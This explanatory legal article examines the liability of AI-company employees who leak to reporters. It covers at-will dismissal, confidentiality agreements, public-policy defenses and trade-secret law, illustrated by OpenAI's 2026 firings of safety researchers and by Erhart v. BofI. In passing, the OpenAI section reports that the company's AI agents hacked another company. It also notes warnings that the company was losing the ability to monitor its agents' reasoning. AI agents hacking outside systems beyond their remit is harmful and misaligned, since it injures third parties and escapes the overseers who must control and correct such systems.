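# Legal liability of AI employees who leak to the press

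## What can happen to an AI employee who talks to a reporter

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and similar companies know things about their employers' models that the public does not, such as how a model scored on a test for dangerous abilities or who overruled whom before a release. Some of them tell reporters. In the United States, contract law, trade secret law, computer-crime statutes and government secrecy rules can each apply to some of these leaks, and a few whistleblower laws protect some of the people who speak up.

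The employer can fire the employee or sue her, and a government prosecutor can charge her with a crime. A lawsuit requires proving much more than a firing does, and a criminal charge requires much more still.

| Consequence | Who brings it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer | In at-will employment, nothing, so long as the real reason is not one the law forbids |
| Civil suit or arbitration | The employer, as owner of the information or party to the contract | That a broken promise or other legal wrong is more likely than not |
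| Criminal prosecution | A federal or state prosecutor | Every element of a specific crime, beyond a reasonable doubt |

Dismissal is the easiest penalty for a company to impose. Most American jobs are "at will", meaning that either side can end them at any time without giving a reason, and section 2922 of the California Labor Code makes this the default for any job with no fixed term. The company can fire an employee on suspicion alone, without proving that she broke her contract, that the information was secret, or that she was the source. It may not fire her for a reason that a statute prohibits, such as race or a protected report of lawbreaking, or for one that violates a fundamental public policy of the state. But she has to challenge the dismissal herself, usually after she has lost her salary and any unvested stock.

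The company has to prove more to win a civil claim. For breach of contract, it has to show a valid agreement, its own performance, the employee's breach and the resulting harm. For misappropriation, which means unlawfully acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret, it first has to show that the information was a trade secret. If her employment agreement has an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator may decide the dispute, and outsiders may never hear of it.

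A prosecutor, not the company, decides whether to bring criminal charges, though the company can complain to the FBI and hand over its access logs. Most of the relevant crimes require proof of what the employee knew or intended.

One leak can lead to any combination of these consequences, and avoiding one does not undo another. For example, a judge's refusal to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a former employee does not give her the job back.

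### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Their case illustrates how dismissal works, although the alleged recipient was an outside safety organization, not the press.

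However, a news story did set off the investigation. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The officers were looking for contacts with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then working with two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR. OpenAI had let the nonprofits in to examine an incident in which its AI agents had hacked another company. Some of the three had used disappearing messages to chat with Greenblatt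 on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety advocacy played no part in the firings. Its October 9 statement, which the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed at length, alleged a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said they had violated policy more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings.

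The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR inquiry, wrote that talking to METR was his job and that the company told him, only orally, that the problem was how he did it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He also told the Journal that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

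Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked nearly a year earlier for that access to be removed, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that all three denied in their letter that they were The Information's source. Greenblatt has also denied being the source.

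An outsider cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled. Because their employment was at will, OpenAI could dismiss them without identifying anything, and the three say they never received a written explanation. If it had sued them in a California court for misappropriating a trade secret, it would have had to identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it could demand evidence about it from them. The episode also suggests that a search for a press source can lead to people being fired over contacts that had nothing to do with the press.

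OpenAI had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. By Aschenbrenner's account, this case also involved no reporter. He later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

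### Why the source is more exposed than the journalist

A newspaper that prints a leak has much stronger legal protection than the employee who supplied it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In 1993 an unknown person intercepted and recorded a cell phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about going to school board members' homes to "blow off their front porches". The tape turned up in the mailbox of Jack Yocum, who led a local taxpayers' group. Yocum gave it to a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who played it on air. The union officials sued both men under federal and state wiretapping laws.

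The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that broadcasting the tape violated those statutes, but it held by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. It relied on three facts: the defendants took no part in the interception, they obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation was about a matter of public concern. The majority reasoned that speech about such a matter does not lose its constitutional protection just because somebody else broke the law to obtain the information, and it applied this rule even though the defendants at least had reason to know that someone had made the tape illegally.

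The Court also protected Yocum, the radio station's source, so giving material to the press does not by itself forfeit constitutional protection. But Yocum had found the tape in his mailbox and had promised nobody anything. An AI company's employee has the information she leaks because her employer trusted her with it, normally under a signed promise to keep it confidential, and courts treat promises differently. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name. If even a newspaper can be liable for breaking its promise, an engineer will struggle to argue that the First Amendment excuses her from keeping hers.

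Against dismissal the First Amendment gives her nothing at all, since it restrains the government and OpenAI is a private company.

The journalist's protection is also limited. Justices Breyer and O'Connor, whose votes the majority needed, wrote separately to say that the holding was narrow and that the tape involved an unusual public concern, a threat of physical harm. *News Gathering Practices After Bartnicki v. Vopper* (Rogers and Grubbs, 2002), a memorandum for media lawyers, points out that at least five justices, these two and the three dissenters, seemed willing to penalize the press on different facts. The majority also expressly declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects the publication of trade secrets. That leaves a large gap for AI leaks, because a company will try to describe almost any technical document as a trade secret.

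Reporters can also be liable for their part in obtaining material. In *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000), a man was illegally taping his neighbor's phone calls, and a television reporter advised him not to edit the tapes or switch the recorder on and off. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find the reporter liable for procuring the illegal taping. A Cincinnati Enquirer reporter who got into the voice mail system of the fruit company Chiquita, with help from a Chiquita lawyer, pleaded guilty to two crimes, and the newspaper paid the company ten million dollars. Rogers and Grubbs think a reporter is at least arguably liable for encouraging a source to obtain trade secret documents in breach of the law or company rules. A well-advised reporter will therefore take what a source offers but avoid telling her what to get, which leaves the source to choose what to copy and to bear most of the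 liability for it.

### Lawsuits and prosecutions so far

As of December 2026, no public case has turned up in which a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models) sued an employee only for talking to journalists. No prosecution for that alone has turned up either, but this finding is less certain because criminal cases over press contacts are harder to find and have been searched for less thoroughly.

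In the cases that have reached court, employees were accused of taking secrets to competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former researcher Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok platform to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. OpenAI has accused a former employee of taking more than 100 confidential files on unreleased hardware to Apple, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. Apple says it has found no evidence of this. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against the Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024, alleging that he stole AI technology while secretly working with two companies in China.

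A press source still faces legal risk. Arbitration is private, and so are the warning letters and settlements that end many disputes before anyone files a claim. Companies also still have time to sue. Federal law gives the owner of a trade secret three years from discovery to sue, and California allows four years for breach of a written contract, so a leak from the summer of 2026 could still lead to a contract suit in early 2030. Apple, which employs many of the same kinds of engineers, has sued people it accused of leaking to the press, including Andrew Aude and Simon Lancaster.

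The more likely explanation for the silence is that suing has two drawbacks that firing someone does not. A complaint tends to confirm that the published story was true, and it lets the defendant demand internal documents about what the company wanted to keep quiet. Companies could quickly decide to sue anyway if a leak gave away a model design that competitors would pay heavily for. Remedies are available. According to PPC Land, xAI asked the court to make Li surrender his personal devices for forensic examination and to award punitive damages, and neither request depends on the recipient being a rival.

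### Four sample disclosures

A source's legal risk depends heavily on what she discloses and how she got it. Four hypothetical leaks illustrate this. In each, a safety researcher at an AI company in California gives information to a newspaper reporter without permission, after signing the usual confidentiality agreement when she joined the company.

- **Disclosure A.** She tells the reporter, in conversation, that managers released a model over the objections of staff. She hands over no document and describes nothing technical.
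- **Disclosure B.** She sends a slide deck containing an unreleased model's test results and its architecture, meaning the internal design of the model. She had the deck for her own work.
- **Disclosure C.** She sends an incident report that she copied from a restricted folder outside her role.
- **Disclosure D.** She describes how a military unit uses the company's model, which she learned on a project that required a security clearance.

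Any of the four could get her fired and might make a story of public importance. They differ in other ways, and the way to judge each one is to ask the following questions in order.

1. What did she sign, and would a court enforce it? A confidentiality agreement can cover information that no statute protects, which makes it the main threat in A.
2. Is the information a trade secret? If so, the company gains stronger remedies and a prosecutor may take an interest. B is the obvious candidate.
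3. Does any law protect telling this to a journalist? Many whistleblower laws protect a report to a government agency and say nothing about the press, so the same facts can be safe to tell one listener and dangerous to tell another.
4. How did she get the material? Copying files she had no business opening, as in C, can be unlawful whatever is in them.
5. Does it involve government secrets? In D the company's wishes may matter less than the government's.
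6. Where does she work? A colleague in London or Paris who leaked the same slide deck would face different rules on both dismissal and whistleblowing.
7. What can the employer prove, and what can it recover? A spoken remark leaves less of a trail than a downloaded file, and a claim that is sound in law may still be worth little in money.

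## What the confidentiality agreement forbids and when a court will enforce it

An AI researcher usually signs a confidentiality agreement when she joins a company, promising not to disclose its non-public information. If she leaves, the company may offer her money or other benefits to sign a separation agreement. These agreements often add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, which she can break without revealing anything secret. The documents that govern her shares may contain further conditions.

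### Reading the agreement

AI companies rarely publish their confidentiality agreements, but lawsuits have made some from other industries public. BofI Federal Bank, an online bank in San Diego, had its internal auditor Charles Erhart sign one in 2013. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the Southern District of California quoted the agreement's main terms while deciding how much of it to enforce.

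The definition of confidential information matters most. BofI's agreement covered trade secrets, as California law defines them, and "Confidential Information", which meant anything "proprietary and confidential in nature". Wording this loose can cover almost any nonpublic information an employee learns at work, including who objected to a decision. Other agreements list examples, in which case an employee should check whether the list ends with a catch-all phrase.

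Erhart's promise applied during his employment and after it, whether he resigned or the bank fired him. Under a clause like this, resigning before calling a reporter protects an employee only from being fired.

The clause let Erhart disclose information only where the bank's business required it or the bank had agreed in writing. Many agreements also exempt information that has become public through no fault of the employee, and disclosures that the law protects. Neither of these last two exceptions helps a press source much. Her information is usually news because it is not public, and the second exception covers her only if a law protects disclosures to the press.

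Erhart also promised to return every record containing confidential information when he left. A researcher who has agreed to a similar term breaches it by keeping a confidential slide deck at home after leaving, even if nobody else ever sees it.

### Facts that are not trade secrets

To be a trade secret, information must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. A contract can cover information that meets neither condition. For example, an employee can validly promise to keep quiet about a staff dispute that has no value to competitors.

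The contract is especially important in California because the state's trade secret statute displaces most other civil claims over taken business information, even if the information turns out not to be a trade secret, but expressly leaves contract claims alone. Judge Bashant of the Southern District of California applied that rule in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), although the bank, BofI, had never made a trade secret claim and argued that the information was not a trade secret. She barred the bank from basing several of its other claims on its general business information, but she let the contract claim go to trial. She also rejected Erhart's argument that the confidentiality agreement was void because it was too broad.

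In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from working in his field. California generally voids contracts that stop people from practicing their profession. An employee who leaked to the press would find this argument harder to make. A ban on talking to newspapers would not stop her from working in her field, so she would have to show that the agreement as a whole effectively did.

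### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI used to have a way to enforce silence without suing anyone. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement the company gave departing employees. According to her account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and made it a breach even to admit that the agreement existed. Futurism, drawing on the same report, said that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. At OpenAI, that stake was often worth millions of dollars.

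In an ordinary contract case, the company has to sue and prove its claim, but under these terms OpenAI could have canceled the equity first and left the former employee to sue for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to tell people what the company had asked of him.

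The day after Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published more documents. Business Insider reported that they included company papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that other senior executives had also signed such terms. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who moved to Anthropic, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

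OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it had not canceled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers. These changes did not release anyone from the duty of confidentiality.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other labs published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Among other things, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. That request went well beyond the right to criticize, because it would have covered some leaks to the press.

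Lawyers for OpenAI employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule, 17 C.F.R. § 240.21F-17. The rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to impede people from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It covers only communication with the SEC, so winning that argument would not have freed anyone to speak to a newspaper.

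The Institute for Law & AI concluded in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that OpenAI had changed its contracts but the law that allowed the old ones remained the same. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees can predict whether a court will do so for them, and that uncertainty alone can keep them quiet.

### What the labs' agreements provide now

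The leading labs' standard contracts for 2025 and 2026 are mostly not public, so the best evidence is what the companies have promised about them. OpenAI's 2024 promises are the most specific. The three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 criticized the company in an open letter, which its old exit agreement would have forbidden. This is consistent with OpenAI having kept those promises, but the three may simply not have signed anything when they left.

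In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised to let people disclose that such a clause exists. A company can revise a policy like this, so an employee should check the current version and her own contract. Other technology companies still enforce such clauses, as Meta did in 2025 when it took former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration.

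OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises are about criticism. A researcher may be free to call her employer reckless but still have a duty not to reveal the test results that convinced her.

### *Apple v. Aude*

Apple's lawsuit against Andrew Aude, a former software engineer, is a clear recent example of a technology company enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a press source. Apple sued him in a California state court in March 2024. Aude had joined the company in 2016 and worked on battery performance, which gave him a view of dozens of sensitive projects. According to MacRumors' *Apple Sues Former Employee for Leaking iPhone's Journal App and More* (2024), Apple alleged that he used his work iPhone to leak information to the media and to employees of other technology companies over five years.

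In its complaint, Apple alleged that Aude read a list of features for Journal, its unannounced iPhone diary app, to a Wall Street Journal reporter in April 2023. It accused him of exchanging more than 1,400 encrypted messages with that reporter and more than 10,000 texts with another at The Information. Apple also said he leaked details of its Vision Pro headset, its plans for complying with regulation and its staff numbers. According to Apple, he admitted that he leaked information to "kill" products and features he disliked.

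Apple accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement and violating labor laws. For the contract claim, it did not need to prove that a team's size or a diary app's feature list was a trade secret. It asked for a jury trial and damages of more than $25,000. The figure was probably standard pleading language rather than an estimate of Apple's loss, because $25,000 separated smaller from larger civil cases in California's courts until the end of 2023.

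Apple and Aude settled, and the case ended in February 2025 without a ruling on whether the agreement was enforceable. Aude posted a public apology calling his leaks to journalists "a profound and expensive mistake" that had ruined hundreds of professional relationships and derailed his career. Apple may have drafted or approved the apology, so it is weak evidence of what he thought. But it does show that a company can want such a suit to warn its other employees, as well as to recover money.

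Aude leaked product news, so he had only a weak argument that the public interest justified breaking his promise of confidentiality. An AI safety researcher who reveals a danger would have a stronger one.

### The public-policy defense

The employee would raise the public-policy defense, arguing that the court should not enforce a contract term because doing so would harm an important public interest. California judges often use a test from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under this test, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcement *clearly* outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The person who broke the promise has to prove this, and California courts have warned judges to refuse enforcement only where the case is "free from doubt".

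The defense worked in *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000). A securities agent had recommended inappropriate investments to a client. He returned the client's money on the condition that the client tell no one, including regulators, what had happened. The client later wrote to the agent's employer, which led to the agent's dismissal and an industry investigation. When the agent sued over the broken promise, the California courts refused to enforce it because national securities policy encouraged this kind of complaint.

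Erhart's dispute with BofI is more useful for judging a leak, because he disclosed information in several ways and Bashant ruled on each separately. Erhart was an internal auditor who came to believe the bank was breaking the law, for instance by withholding information from the SEC when it answered a subpoena. In early 2015 he reported his concerns to the SEC and to the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. BofI fired him that June. In October he sued for retaliation, and The New York Times reported on the suit the next day. Shares in the bank's parent company fell thirty percent. Days later BofI countersued him and separately sued his mother and his former girlfriend.

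Erhart raised several whistleblower laws as defenses to the countersuit. In February 2017 Bashant decided which of these defenses could go to trial. She accepted that BofI had strong reasons for enforcing its agreement. The agreement protected trade secrets and customers' privacy, and people should generally keep the contracts they freely make. She weighed those reasons against the public interest in whistleblowing.

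#### Regulators

Bashant held that BofI could not enforce the agreement against Erhart for what he told the SEC and the Comptroller's office. State and federal whistleblower laws protect such reports, and an SEC rule forbids companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements to stop them.

#### Documents taken

Erhart had emailed bank files to his personal account, printed others and copied some to a USB drive. Courts disagree about whether public policy can excuse taking documents like this. One judge wrote that public policy does not let disgruntled employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of an employer's documents. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against an employee who had copied tens of thousands of pages without opening the files. But it saw some merit in an exception for documents that a whistleblower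 reasonably needs.

Bashant adopted that narrower approach, reasoning that whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations and that a company might destroy the evidence before anyone investigates. Erhart said that he had chosen each document because it related to a specific allegation, and that his work had given him proper access to all of them. Bashant left it to a jury to decide whether taking them had been reasonably necessary.

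#### Family

Erhart had emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers, which he said was for safekeeping. She opened the email briefly and did not share it with anyone. He had also looked at bank files on his girlfriend's computer. Bashant also left these issues to the jury. If jurors found that he had been protecting relevant evidence that he reasonably believed might be destroyed, the bank could not enforce the agreement on this point. Otherwise, it could recover for the breach.

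#### The press

BofI alleged that Erhart had also given confidential information to The New York Times before his lawyer sent the paper the complaint. On this allegation, Bashant followed *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a federal law protecting corporate whistleblowers did not cover leaks to the media, because Congress had listed who could receive a protected report and had not included reporters. She applied the same reasoning to the other whistleblower statutes Erhart relied on. If the bank proved that he had leaked the information to the press, his whistleblower defenses would not cover that leak.

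Bashant did not decide whether he had leaked anything. The bank had shown only that he and his lawyer had communicated with a reporter, and both denied disclosing confidential information. She also did not weigh the public interest in a particular news story against the bank's interest in secrecy, although she had done so for the other disclosures. A future source could argue that some stories are important enough to pass the general public-policy test even without a supporting statute. Bashant's wording offers little support for that argument, though, because one of the defenses she was discussing was based on general public policy rather than a statute.

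#### The public complaint

Erhart had also put bank information in his lawsuit. Bashant held that he could include what was reasonably necessary to pursue his retaliation claims, and left the question of what was necessary for trial as well. Reporters can read a public complaint, and the Times story that drove down the share price appeared the day after Erhart filed his. However, a whistleblower can use this route only if she has a genuine claim to bring, and she could lose the protection if she pads the complaint with secrets for reporters to find.

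### The verdict

After a three-week trial in 2022, a jury found that BofI had retaliated against Erhart and defamed him. It awarded him $1 million for the retaliation and $500,000 for the bank's statement that he was incompetent at his job. He got nothing for lost pay because he had failed to give the bank an estimate of it before trial.

The bank brought eight claims against Erhart and lost all of them. The 2020 order and the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023) together record the outcome of each claim.

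| BofI's claim | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Breach of the confidentiality agreement | Jury rejected it |
| Conversion (wrongfully taking property) | Judge narrowed it in 2020, mainly to customers' and employees' personal data; jury rejected the rest |
| Breach of the duty of loyalty | Judge narrowed it to personal data; jury rejected the rest |
| Negligence | Judge narrowed it to personal data; jury rejected the rest |
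| Fraud, over alleged "rogue investigations" | Judge ended it at trial for lack of evidence |
| California Penal Code § 502, the state's computer-access statute | Jury rejected it |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-access law | Jury rejected it |
| Unfair competition | Judge ruled for Erhart in 2020, after the bank offered to drop it |

The verdict does not establish that press leaks are protected, because a jury that rejects a contract claim need not explain why. These jurors may have thought that Erhart leaked nothing to the Times, that the bank suffered no harm, or that public policy excused what he did.

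BofI's appeal did not settle whether the agreement was enforceable either. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the award in a non-precedential decision that dealt with retaliation, defamation and damages. Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025) reported that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 6, 2025, which left Erhart's win in place after ten years.

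### Why a regulator counts for more than a newspaper

A judge weighing public policy first looks for evidence that lawmakers have already taken a side. They have passed many laws protecting reports to regulators but far fewer protecting disclosures to newspapers, and a judge may see the omission as deliberate. In *Tides*, the Ninth Circuit pointed out that Congress had protected "any disclosure" of certain information by federal government employees, which showed that Congress knew how to write a broader law when it wanted one.

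A leak to the press can also harm the company more than a report to a regulator, because a regulator can investigate a danger without publishing the model's design, whereas any competitor can read a newspaper story. An employee who could have gone to a regulator will therefore struggle to show that she needed to go to a reporter.

The best reply is that sometimes there is no suitable regulator, or no law has been broken. LawAI's example is a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model could help someone make biological weapons. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who reported this risk might have had no protection. This is a serious argument for changing the law, and California has partly done so. It is weaker as a defense in a contract case, because judges rarely find a clear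 public policy that legislators have not enacted.

### Statutes that limit silencing terms

Some statutes make parts of these agreements unenforceable without a judge having to weigh competing interests. The most useful to a press source is section 12964.5 of the California Government Code, which bars employers from requiring employees to sign away the right to disclose "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", whether as a condition of employment or in return for a raise or bonus. Similar limits apply to separation agreements, though not to some negotiated settlements of existing claims. The section covers harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, and it does not restrict whom she may tell. She can therefore tell a reporter about sexual harassment at an AI company despite an ordinary confidentiality clause.

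The section's reach beyond conduct of that kind is much less clear. If a company lied to the state about a model's safety tests, an employee could argue that the lie was an unlawful act in her workplace. The company would answer that the section belongs to California's employment discrimination law and concerns how employers treat people at work. The employee's argument has a real basis in the text, but relying on it would be risky. The section also expressly allows employers to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

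The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents courts from enforcing nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses in sexual assault and sexual harassment disputes if the employee agreed to them before the dispute arose. It does not affect a company's ability to protect trade secrets or proprietary information. Separate labor laws protect some discussion of pay and working conditions.

Since January 2026, section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks. Unlike section 1102.5, it can apply even if nobody has broken a law. But it only covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem, so it doesn't cover reports to journalists.

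### Disclosures A and B

In disclosure A, the researcher tells a reporter that managers released a model over staff objections. Under a definition as broad as BofI's, this is probably confidential information, so she breaks her promise by telling the reporter, even though she hands over no document. If she also signed a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's old one, calling the decision reckless would be a further breach, even if every fact behind it were already public.

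Her defense depends largely on whether the release was unlawful. If she had good reason to think it was, she could try a defense under section 12964.5, subject to the uncertainty described above. If the managers merely showed bad judgment, she has only the general public-policy argument, which no court decision discussed here applied to a press leak. She may still do reasonably well in practice because, unless the agreement sets a fixed sum for each breach, the company has to show what the remark cost it, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on embarrassment.

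Disclosure B is worse for her. The slide deck contains test results and the model's architecture, both of which a typical agreement would cover. She was allowed to use the deck at work, but not to send it to a newspaper. Including the architecture also undermines her public-policy defense. If the test results show a danger, she can argue that the public needed to know about them, but readers do not need the model's internal design to understand that it failed a safety test. Removing the architecture slides would have strengthened her position, though sending the rest would still have broken her promise.

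If she had instead sent the test results to the California attorney general and met the conditions of section 1107.1, the company could not have used her contract to stop her. She would have had a good argument for including the documents reasonably necessary to support her report, as Erhart did, but she would have needed a separate justification for the architecture slides.

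## Deciding whether the leaked information is a trade secret

If the leaked information was a trade secret, the company can sue under two statutes as well as for breach of contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 law, lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court, and California has its own trade secret statute. Some thefts of trade secrets are also federal crimes.

### The federal and California definitions

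The federal definition of a trade secret, in section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including plans, designs, methods and code. The information need not be written down, so a researcher can reveal a trade secret from memory.

The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A large AI company can usually prove this with evidence of its passwords, restricted folders and signed confidentiality agreements. It would have more trouble with a slide deck it had sent to outside partners who had not promised to keep it confidential. The measures need only be reasonable, so the leak does not itself prove that they were inadequate.

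The information must also have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people who could profit from it, mostly competitors, do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016 the definition referred to "the public" instead of these people. Under the current wording, a training technique that every rival lab already uses is not a trade secret, even if the public does not know about it.

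California's definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also requires reasonable secrecy measures and independent economic value. But Snell & Wilmer's *Anything but Uniform* (2015) noted that California left out the requirement that the information not be readily ascertainable. As a result, different sides have to prove whether it was readily ascertainable under the two laws.

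That difference cost one company a $57 million judgment in 2026. Comet Technologies, which makes components for chip manufacturing, had sued its competitor XP Power over thousands of confidential files that came from former Comet engineers. The trial judge told the jury that XP Power had to prove that the information was readily ascertainable, which is the California rule. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because federal law required Comet to prove that it was not. The court added that the test is what another expert could have learned by proper means, regardless of what the defendant did. An employee accused of leaking a model's architecture could therefore defend herself against a DTSA claim by pointing to published papers from which a specialist could easily have worked it out, even if she had never read them.

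### What AI company employees know

The table applies these definitions to information that AI employees commonly have. A court could rate a particular document differently.

| Information | Economic value from secrecy | What the two sides would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Strong | Whether the company has released them |
| Architecture | Strong if it is new | How much of it rivals already use or could infer |
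| Training methods | Strong if they are new | The same, and whether knowing what failed would save a rival money |
| Unreleased test results | Mixed | Whether the results would help a rival or only worry the public |
| Launch dates | Fairly strong, but brief | Whether a rival could have acted on the date in time |
| Safety incidents | Disputed | Whether the leak explains the technical cause or only reveals that something went wrong |
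| Internal disagreements | Usually weak | Whether the dispute reveals business strategy |
| Evidence of wrongdoing | Depends on what it contains | Whether the wrongdoing has any value to a competitor |

Model weights are the clearest case of a trade secret, because anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. They stop being secret if the company lets the public download them.

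Launch dates lose their value once the company announces the product. Until then, a rival that knew the date could bring its own release forward. An employee who leaked the date a month early would not escape liability just because the company later announced it.

Internal disagreements are harder to classify. FindLaw's *An Introduction to California Trade Secrets Law* lists business plans and corporate minutes and agendas among the everyday material that can qualify, but whether minutes qualify depends on what they contain. Minutes that set out next year's prices would be much more likely to qualify than minutes that record an argument about whether a model was safe.

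Many leaked documents contain several of these kinds of information, and the company cannot simply call the whole file a trade secret. In *Wilbur-Ellis v. Gompert* (2026), another case in WilmerHale's bulletin, an agricultural distributor sued four former employees over customer and strategy files. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, ruled for the employees partly because the distributor never clearly identified its secrets.

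### Embarrassing facts and evidence of wrongdoing

Suppose a company releases a model that failed an internal safety test, and an employee tells a reporter about the failure. The company might lose customers as a result, but it is debatable whether that makes the failure a trade secret.

The company would point out that the definition covers business information and *potential* value, and that it refers to people who could profit from the information's "disclosure or use". A competitor could quote the failed test to the company's customers, and an investor who heard about it early could sell shares.

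The employee would answer that this reading is too broad. Almost any unflattering fact about a company would help its competitors, so nearly all criticism based on inside knowledge would become misappropriation. She could also argue that the failed test's value is not "independent". A training method is valuable because of what people can do with it, whereas the failed test matters to the company mainly because disclosing it would hurt the company's reputation.

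The employee's reading fits the purpose of trade secret law better, but the law's wording supports the company's reading enough that she should not count on winning. Her position also depends on how much she reveals. Saying that the model failed a biological weapons test gives a competitor very little, but explaining which training change caused the failure and how engineers tried to fix it could save a competitor months of work.

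Nothing in the definition of a trade secret excludes evidence of illegal conduct. The DTSA gives immunity for certain confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to government officials and lawyers, which suggests that Congress assumed such evidence can contain trade secrets. That does not make the wrongdoing itself a trade secret. For example, an employee might need to include a secret technique in her report to explain how the company had misled a regulator, and the technique could qualify even if the deception did not. Few companies would want to claim the deception as well, since they would have to tell a judge that it was valuable because nobody knew about it.

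### Why telling a reporter can be enough

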